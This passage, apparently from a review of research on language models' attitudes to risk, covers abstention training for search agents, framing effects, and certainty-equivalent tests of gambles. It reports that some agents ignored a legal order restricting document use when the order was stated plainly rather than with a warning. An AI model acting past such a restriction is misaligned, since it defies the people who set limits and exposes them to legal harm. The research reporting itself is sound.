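At γ = 0.2, AWA-RL gives about four more right answers per 100 questions than the fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same number of wrong ones. That advantage mostly disappears among the more cautious models. The researchers prefer γ = 0.2 because it does best on their own measure, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on answered questions. That measure penalises errors only lightly. If each wrong answer loses points, the γ = 0.2 model scores higher than the γ = 1 model only when the penalty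 is less than about 0.6 points.

AWA-RL therefore makes it safer to train a search agent to decline to answer, but the agent still learns only one level of caution, because the reward varies with the difficulty of the question and not with the harm an error would do.

### When words describe the stakes

Outside benchmarks, an agent usually has to infer the stakes from a description. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, compared two descriptions of a legal order that restricted what an agent could do with certain documents. One included an explicit warning, and the other only stated the facts. The agent should have held back in both cases.

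DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven cases with the warning and in none with the factual description. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with the description, and Gemini 3 Flash 43% and 14%, but with only seven cases those two gaps could be chance. The pattern was also inconsistent in a second set of tasks, where DeepSeek showed no gap and Gemini's was slightly reversed. The finding is not established, but it is a concern because an agent that relies on alarming words could miss a serious risk that someone describes plainly.

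The wording of probabilities can also affect the advice models give. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models advised on high-stakes questions. Stating the same probability as a gain or as a loss changed the type of advice in about a third of the matched sets. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals.

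### Attitudes to monetary gambles

Economists measure attitudes to risk with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone values as much as a gamble. A 50% chance of $20 is worth $10 on average, so a person who would swap it for a sure $8 is risk-averse. A model with a consistent attitude to gambles may still not respond to a stated penalty for errors. The models Wu and colleagues tested, for example, handled a pure gamble well but did badly with the same payoffs on exam questions.

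Early studies borrowed their methods from research on people. In 2024, Jia and colleagues fitted models' choices to prospect theory, which describes how people treat losses differently from gains, and Ross and colleagues used gambling games to measure certainty equivalents. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, applied the gambling method to two small models role-playing 400 invented people. Llama 3 8B's descriptions of these people's attitudes to risk didn't carry over to its decisions for them. When asked directly, it labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse, but when it chose between gambles on their behalf, its choices for men and women were almost identical.

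The researchers then trained the models on pairs of statements, rewarding the one that matched a person's supposed attitude, such as enjoying risky bets. They report that this brought the models' choices closer to those attitudes, so training can change such preferences. But the attitudes came from the models' own labels, which include the stereotype about women.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles and varied the order of the options, the wording as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain itself. Leading reasoning models usually picked the option with the higher expected payoff, however the choice was presented. Conversational models changed their choices much more. Open models that came in both a conversational and a reasoning version differed in the same way, so Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical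 reasoning is the main cause. The test used only three basic pairs of gambles, and many open reasoning models picked the option with the higher expected payoff less often when they saw a list of past outcomes instead of stated probabilities.

Newer models continue this trend. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency). The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1 and 9.29 for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6 it was 9.49, which is as close to neutral as the test could measure. Rewording the offer or reordering the options barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was less stable. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. The researchers think newer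 models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value.

That steadiness doesn't extend to larger sums. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. This response to stakes differs from the one RiskEval tested for, because multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the threshold t unchanged.

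Some models also become more cautious when they choose for a person. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself to 7.76 when it chose for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50.

In realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13. In one, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as risk aversion. But if the explanation is accurate, Opus 5 didn't see more autonomy as a gain, so it wasn't giving up something it wanted in return for certainty.
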